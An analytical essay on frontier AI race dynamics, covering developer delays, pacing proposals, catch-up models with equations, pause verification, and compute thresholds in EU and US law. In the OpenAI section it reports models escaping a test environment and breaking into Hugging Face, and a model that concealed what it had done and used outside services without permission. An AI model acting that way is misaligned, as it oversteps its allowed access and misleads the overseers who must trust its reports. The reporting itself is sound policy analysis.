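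### OpenAI's delays and its cancelled model

One of OpenAI's delays came in a market where followers were its main competitors. In July 2025, OpenAI was about to release its first open-weight model in years. Altman postponed it for more safety tests because, as Samaa TV quotes him, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Moonshot launched Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the same day. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August. Followers' progress evidently didn't force OpenAI to keep to its schedule, though a strong competing model could also have given it a commercial reason to spend longer on its own model.

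The delays of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for some weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

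On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model for such a reason. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

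OpenAI attributed all this to the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's abilities and its own rapid progress, and mentioned no competitor. Anthropic, its nearest rival, was not slowing down. Four days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had concluded that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI gave up some speed without any promise that Anthropic would do the same.

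Competition may still have played a part by encouraging caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long the caution would last. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited access to businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities, and that it advertised the model as better than Anthropic's best. Since OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed the release.

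On September 28, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model followed instructions less closely than OpenAI considered safe, concealed what it had or hadn't done, and used outside services beyond its assignment without asking. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes these findings to an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The findings are sufficient reason to hold the model back, and none of them involves a rival.

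The timing may have helped too. The announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, while companies were under pressure over the abuse of their models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and followers were months away from matching the frontier. By November 23, a version of GPT-6.2 Sol was reaching ChatGPT users (MacRumors, 2026). The cancellation shows that OpenAI will withhold a model that fails its tests when it has another strong one to sell. A leader with no competitive model on the market would face a harder choice.

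### Anthropic's hold and its six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also withholding new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improved.

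*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Another Anthropic experiment, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones, would have a larger effect according to the same group's modelling. If Anthropic continued it throughout the period when AI accelerates its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

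A delay of a few days would hardly change any rival's position, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay that hurt its ability to compete. The release hold could cost Anthropic more in lost sales, but it also prevents rivals from distilling the model, so it may protect Anthropic's technical lead as well as the public. The published reasons concern misuse, and no public evidence shows whether Anthropic also wanted to protect its lead.

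Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but claims Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this only in part, writing that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

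Followers appear more clearly in Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. One reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a concern that covers Chinese developers even though they trail. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. On that reasoning, leaders would have less room for caution if followers came closer.

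## What followers do to a pause or slowdown

A leader that stops improving its models to work on safety stays ahead only until a follower catches up. If the nearest developer that carries on is six months behind, the leader has about six months for safety work before that developer starts building more capable models than the leader's. People who want AI to slow down disagree about how much time safety work needs, and therefore about how many developers have to join a slowdown.

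### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he favoured a slowdown, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

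Amodei calls for pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible without stopping. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
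- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, but they let competitors check that a company is keeping its promise to go slower.

In November, Amodei proposed a speed limit, which Lifland quotes and calls promising. A developer would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the delay from this rule, and from Anthropic's 14-day experiment if the company continued it.

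| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. Even so, the delays fit within a lead of about half a year.

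The waiting period could unintentionally help followers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose a similar rule with a nine-month wait, and point out that the public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for AI research. They welcome this because society would have more time to respond. But while the leader waited, a foreign follower could use the model for its own research or distil it. The leader could prevent this by delaying the release, but it would lose sales.

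Lifland and colleagues suggest other rules. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. Eventually, outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates and the government would set a maximum, perhaps a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

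### Which followers set the limit

The time budget for a slowdown depends on the nearest developer that doesn't take part. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down, Meta and SpaceXAI, which are already close to being leaders, could catch up. An American law could bind Meta, SpaceXAI and Amazon. The nearest developer outside its reach would probably be Moonshot. On Raschka's December figures, Moonshot was closer to the frontier than Amazon, so binding Amazon would add no time unless Moonshot also slowed down.

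If an agreement included China, the remaining followers would include European developers such as Mistral, which seem to be much further behind. The European Union can regulate Mistral, so Amodei's proposed coordination among democracies could cover it too. American law can affect foreign followers only indirectly, for example by restricting chip exports or making distillation harder. It also can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If Congress ordered Amazon to stop improving Ergo, a developer in another country could keep improving it from the published weights.

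Even domestic followers might be exempt from a slowdown, depending on how the law is worded. Amodei's waiting period covers frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might not apply to a follower's new model that only matches what the leaders had months before. Exempting followers would not advance the frontier while they caught up. But more companies would have similar capabilities when the slowdown ended, and in most of the race models discussed earlier, close rivals take less care.

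The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* treats catching up as desirable. In its scenario, called Plan A, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies reach the frontier. This is much safer under an agreement that binds all of them than under an American law, which would give foreign developers the research without stopping them from going further.

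### Catching a leader that has stopped

A follower that learns from the leader has less to learn as it gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses this to work out how long a leader can stop before a follower catches up. Let G be the gap between them, measured in months of progress at the leader's normal speed. Each month the follower gains a by its own research and a share δ of the gap by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

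dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The follower's own research closes a fixed amount each month, while learning from the leader closes a fixed share of what remains. Starting from a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months, or simply G₀/a if it learns nothing from the leader.

Suppose a follower stays exactly four months behind a leader that makes one month of progress per month. The follower's total speed must also be one month per month, so a + 4δ = 1. The table shows how long the follower takes to catch up if the leader stops, depending on how much of the follower's progress is its own.

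| Own progress per month (a) | Share of gap closed by learning (δ) | Months to catch up | Months to catch up if learning also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 7.4 | 16.0 |

All three followers look the same before the pause because each is four months behind, so a measured lag doesn't show how long a pause could last. The last column applies if the leader also cuts off everything the follower learns from it, including distillation, leaked methods and published research. No leader could do this completely, since a follower can keep learning from models, papers and data that are already public.

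Lifland and colleagues put America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculated what this implies. For a follower that was keeping pace, the ratio of catch-up time to the original lead is

(1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u,

where u = δG₀/a compares what the follower gains from the leader with what it gains by itself. A six-month lead that takes twelve months to close has a ratio of 2, which means that about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. With an eight-month lead the share is 58 percent, and with a four-month lead it is 94 percent.

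These shares are only the AI Futures Project's judgement in another form, and the higher ones are hard to reconcile with how much compute followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai use for experiments. If half of a follower's progress came from the leader, a six-month lead would last 8.3 months.

A leader that loses part of its lead by pausing can regain some of it. With a = 0.5, a three-month halt cuts a four-month lead to 1.5 months. When the leader resumes full speed, the follower at first has less to learn from it than before the halt, so the lead widens, reaching 3.4 months after a year. If the follower did all its own research, the lead would fall to one month and stay there.

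### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the leader continues at a reduced speed ν, where 1 is its normal speed, the gap moves gradually towards

G* = (ν − a)/δ,

and at time t it is G* + (G₀ − G*)·e^(−δt). When ν is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes. It can learn from a leader that is ahead of it, but only its own research can take it past. Applied to the same three followers, the equation gives these results:

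| Leader's speed | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | caught after 4.0 months | caught after 5.5 months | caught after 7.4 months |
| One quarter | caught after 5.3 months | caught after 8.8 months | lead shrinks towards zero |
| One half | caught after 8.0 months | lead shrinks towards zero | lead settles at 1.3 months |
| Three quarters | caught after 16.0 months | lead settles at 2.0 months | lead settles at 2.7 months |

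Slowing down can delay the frontier for longer than stopping. With a = 0.5, a leader that stops can delay the frontier by 5.5 months before the follower catches up. A leader that runs at half speed for two years delays it by twelve months, but its lead is then only 0.2 months. If it then discovered a serious problem and had to stop, the follower would catch up in about twelve days. Running at three-quarters speed for two years would delay the frontier by only six months, but would leave the leader enough of a lead to stop for about 3.4 months.

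This calculation assumes constant speeds, but in Gan's full model AI speeds up research and compute grows. The model starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's model of three companies, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to reach that end point and runs a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops. The follower's AI adds its own risk, so the total is 80 percent when both race.

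In this model, some slowdowns make the world less safe. One rule, similar to Amodei's waiting period, makes developers use older models for AI research. Under this rule, the risk from the leader's AI alone falls from 75 to 68 percent, but the total risk rises from 80 to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI contributes most to research and each extra month is most dangerous. The follower uses this time to narrow the gap with a less safe system. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay more evenly. If the leader puts 5 percent of its compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety, the total risk falls to 41 percent.

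Gan assumes that all danger ends when the first developer reaches the final level, perhaps because it can then defend everyone. If the follower's AI instead stays dangerous until the follower also reaches that level, racing carries a 99 percent risk. The rule about older models lowers the risk to 97 percent, and the 5 percent limit lowers it to 86 percent. The finding that a waiting period increases risk therefore depends on Gan's assumption, as does the hope that a leader can make the world safe by slowing down alone.

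### Whether slowing hands over the lead

Many people who oppose a unilateral pause worry that a rival, usually China, will take the lead. Amodei shares this worry and would hold talks with China while keeping chip controls in place. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States can restrain China in ways other than developing AI as fast as it can.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* gives two reasons to think America's lead could disappear quickly. First, if Chinese leaders don't yet regard AGI as a priority, they could change their minds, and they have a record of quickly moving capital into whatever they consider strategic. Second, a breakthrough at an American laboratory probably wouldn't stay secret for years. In the catch-up model, new investment would raise a and leaks would raise δ, so an estimate based on how followers behave now could be too long.

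Others think followers would slow down if the leaders did. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies went slower, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. mtslive sees a tension between the popular claims that Chinese developers progress mostly by copying American models and that they would overtake the Americans if the Americans slowed down. mtslive speculates that if the first claim is largely true, a US slowdown might slow everyone without a treaty. tilmanr and Schaeffer similarly think the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

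The catch-up model partly resolves the tension, because a follower can slow down and catch up at the same time. With a = 0.5, the follower's speed falls by half between the leader's halt and the moment the follower draws level. A leader has more time when its followers depend on it, but they stay behind indefinitely only if it keeps moving at least as fast as their own research would carry them.

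Long before it slows down, a leader could also make itself harder to copy. In the example, the steady lead at full speed is (1 − a)/δ. Halving δ would eventually double the lead from four months to eight and the longest possible halt from 5.5 months to 11.1. Anthropic thinks that closing loopholes in export controls and curbing distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a = 0.5, a twelve-month lead would require δ to fall by two thirds, and even then the lead would be only about nine months after two years. If chip controls also cut the follower's own research to a = 0.25, halving δ would eventually produce a twelve-month lead. Anthropic's range seems possible only if both measures work much better than they have so far.

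Whether a country can accept losing some of its lead also depends on how valuable that lead is. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why it would matter more than manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of it. On this view, losing a few months of lead might matter little with today's models, but it could matter far more if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

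### The argument from compute

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's real advantage over China is its compute. A research lead of a few months could disappear through theft or copying, but China would need years to match American computing capacity. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about nine to one. An earlier essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put it at ten to one and growing, while RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of just over six to one.

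Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American developer could therefore match the Chinese developer's speed with 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese developer, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43 percent of its compute left.

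A country can also use compute to run more copies of a finished model. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for running AI. Parrack thinks the United States could then run several AI defenders for every attacker, even if the two countries' models were equally good. Pacing may also slow companies less than it seems to, since recent setbacks have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. It would also give American companies time to secure their models against spies, and any lead is unreliable without that security.

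If American research is 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, as in Parrack's figures, a Chinese developer's own speed is about 0.53 on the scale used above. An American leader could then cut its speed by almost half without ever falling behind, although its lead would eventually almost disappear. Gan's main scenario is much more favourable to the leader. The follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at equal capability, which corresponds to less than 2 percent of the leader's compute. The leader could therefore cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to under 1 percent and stay ahead.

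Those two accounts can't both be right. Gan also calculated cases in which the follower starts six months behind but does more research of its own. If its own research is 42 percent as fast as the leader's, it catches up with a halted leader in 7.6 months. At 71 percent, it takes 6.0 months. Parrack's estimate is between these, at about seven months. I find that more plausible than a full year because it is based on the compute that followers have.

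The compute argument therefore supports a moderate slowdown better than a long halt. It would weaken if export controls failed or if China combined its developers' compute when the United States couldn't, both of which Parrack considers. Either would reduce the 3.5-fold compute gap between individual companies, which matters more for the speed of research than the nine-fold gap between countries. The argument also applies only to followers with less compute. Amazon and Meta have plenty, so if a law left them out, lawmakers could not rely on the leaders' hardware to keep them behind.

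### Years of delay and a deal with China

Amodei thinks one or two extra years could make a large difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the research. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

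The AI Futures Project also has a plan for gaining time before a deal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose first having auditors verify how companies divide their computing power, then capping the share that goes to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable. Lifland and colleagues think domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so if China keeps going, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

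Gan's results support this view of what a deal would add. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, the total risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. If the follower pauses too, the risk is 27 percent. But the leader can't pause alone for more than twelve months without losing its lead, while a joint pause can last two years, which cuts the risk to 7 percent. These figures all assume that the danger ends when the first developer finishes. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 94 percent after the leader's twelve-month pause and 79 percent after the two-year joint pause, mainly because the follower does less safety research in the model. An agreement that required both sides to do the same amount of safety research would therefore reduce the risk more than an agreement only to pause.

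### How long an agreement could hold

A joint pause becomes harder to enforce as it goes on. The gap between the two sides' models stays the same, but both sides can keep building data centres, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a follower that secretly resumed research on the first day would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7.

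Gan calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. Suppose inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and that the leader has w months to respond before it loses its lead. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if its cheating comes to light and the race resumes. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

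2.5 ≥ 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2·e^(−mw), or equivalently mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

At the start w is 12, so m has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of finding a secret programme in time. This removes the incentive to cheat because a country that is caught loses so much, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three.

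As w shrinks, m has to rise, which makes monitoring more expensive. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for an m above 0.056. At that level, w has to be at least 6.9 months, and it falls below this 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the 18.9 months to 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the leader needs one month to restart its research after discovering a violation, the 18.9 months shrink to 14.8.

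Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The calculation also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military or commercial secrets. It still shows that a long pause needs either monitoring that improves over time or a limit on the growth of compute. This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts from 2035 to 2040. Lifland and colleagues recognise that unused compute could lead to very fast progress if an agreement collapsed, so they propose "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing hardware.

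An agreement is also harder to sustain when the follower's compute is closer to the leader's. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would agree to pay for that at the original cost, but both would at half the cost. Cheaper verification therefore matters most between near equals, and governments can work on it before they agree to slow down. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

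## How compute thresholds treat followers

A law that makes AI developers test their models or slow down has to define which developers it covers. European and American lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. They wanted to cover the most capable models, but followers usually reach a given capability with much less compute than the leaders needed. A follower can therefore match a leader's regulated model from the year before and stay below the threshold.

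### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before it knows what the model will be able to do. A regulator that uses a compute threshold can therefore learn about a powerful model while the developer is still training it.

The amount is also fairly easy to estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation,

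C ≈ 6·P·D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A high threshold also exempts small developers. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. At that price per operation, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $17 million, more than most universities and young companies can spend on one model.

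*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports compute thresholds only as a first filter. It recommends that crossing the threshold lead to notification and closer scrutiny, and that evaluations then help decide which precautions a model needs. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold as the technology changes and combine it with other measures.

### The three laws

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
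|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

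SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million.

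The European threshold only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A provider can try to show that its model is not, though the Commission won't accept good safeguards as an argument. The chance to contest the presumption could help a follower that used a lot of compute inefficiently. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A follower that trains efficiently may therefore still fall under the European rules, but only if someone notices its model. The two American laws have no similar way to cover models below their thresholds.

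### Which followers cross the thresholds

The next table compares some models with the thresholds. The DeepSeek V3 figure comes from the calculation above and leaves out later training. Meta published the Llama figure. The others are Epoch AI's estimates, and Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
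| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Mistral Large 2 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

The European threshold covers Europe's main entrant, which seems to be well behind the leaders, but not Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The American threshold covers Grok 4 but not GPT-5. Both thresholds count the computation used to train a model, and developers differ widely in how much capability they get from the same amount.

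Followers' compute also grows. If Moonshot's training compute grew fourfold a year from Kimi K2.5's level, it would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about five months, in mid-2026, and 10²⁶ in early 2028. Kimi K3 may therefore already be above the European threshold. Even above 10²⁶, a developer with low revenue would escape most of the American duties. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million was about a fifth of the amount at which California requires a safety framework.

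### How a fixed threshold ages

If a capability first takes C₀ operations and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor e each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / eᵗ.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, the rate used earlier, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The requirement drops below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 years). If it falls threefold each year, this takes about 25 months.

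An older case shows a drop of the same size. Pilz and colleagues report that two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper hardware contributed to that saving, but only better algorithms and data reduce the amount of compute counted toward a threshold.

Distillation brings followers under a compute threshold sooner than better algorithms alone would. Suppose a leader reaches a capability with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower matches it six months later. Better algorithms would have cut the compute needed to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then. If distillation cut it by another factor of five, the follower would need only 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already under the European threshold. By the same reasoning, a follower five months behind would need about a tenth of the leader's compute. That is close to the estimated one-eleventh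 for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, though one pair of models is little evidence.

As developers spend more on training, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them would be far from the frontier by then. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold can also miss models with abilities that once caused concern, because developers can reach those abilities with less compute.

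### When leaders fall below the threshold

Leaders benefit from efficiency too. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, these include some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. Anthropic also clarified, according to the post by backslashN, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

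SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer in California if it has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. But frontier developers only have to publish reports on new models above the threshold, so a leader could advance the frontier with a smaller model and not have to report on it. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but the law is also supposed to work for companies that would rather not publish them.

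A leader could also stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. If it trained every model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency improved sixfold a year, its effective compute would still grow sixfold a year. It would probably fall behind rivals that also used more compute, but it could remain a capable developer without counting as a frontier developer under California or New York law.

Europe's lower threshold should cover most of the models Kaplan described, unless "considerably less" means less than a tenth. The EU's definition also includes any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced, however little compute it took. Kaplan said that outsiders have usually overestimated Claude's training compute, so regulators can't rely on outside estimates to find developers that should have notified them. The estimates for followers in the table above may also be too high.

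The disclosure also bears on a dispute in Washington over a federal bill that Anthropic drafted. The bill, which leaked in October, would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold, and argues that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

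Sacks's figure is at least ten times too high for most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold near 10²⁷ FLOP would have excluded most of one leader's models and probably every model from the Chinese followers. The worry about small companies is still reasonable, because training at 10²⁵ FLOP costs only tens of millions of dollars and chips keep getting cheaper. But that worry supports light duties just above the threshold more than it supports a much higher threshold.

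A federal law could also remove existing protections. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the leaked draft was not clearly better than no federal law, given how much state law it would have overridden.

### Whose compute counts in distillation

When a follower trains on a leader's answers, it benefits from the compute that trained the leader's model. The European Commission's guidelines leave nearly all of that compute out of the follower's total. They exclude the compute used to train a parent model in distillation but include the compute used to generate private synthetic data (text a model writes for use in training). If the follower generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

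Answers are cheap to generate compared with training the model that writes them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. The highest of Lambert's estimates for the data that Moonshot and MiniMax collected was 400 billion tokens, which would have taken

2 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP

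to generate. That is less than 4 percent of the European threshold. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at 25,000 tokens each, would add about 3.4 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. This could matter if Alibaba used all of the data for one model. Training the model that wrote the answers may have taken close to 10²⁶ FLOP, none of which would count.

It is hard to get a follower to report even the compute that counts. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so a follower would have to guess how much compute each answer took. A company that got answers through fraudulent accounts also won't want to declare them. The compute used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count at all, because the Commission thinks developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. So if someone publishes a large set of Claude's answers, followers can train on them without counting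 the compute that generated them.

If a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute that trained them towards the new model's total. A company that began with DeepSeek V3 and added 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training would cross the European threshold. If the company instead trained a new model on V3's answers, V3's training compute would not count.

Under another rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes legally responsible for the modified model, as its provider, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may be that large at present.

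The rule protects the many small companies that adapt open-weight models, but it is poorly suited to changes that make a model more dangerous. In the distillation experiments described earlier, training on as few as 15,000 harmless examples weakened small models' refusals. Deliberately removing safeguards also takes very little compute, so whoever does it would not become the provider. The Commission reasons that a model's original developer can't foresee the effects of very large modifications. This implies that the developer should anticipate small ones, including attempts to remove the model's safeguards, when it assesses the risks of releasing the weights.

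New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. Later amendments, which brought the act's definitions close to California's, probably removed the clause on distilled models.

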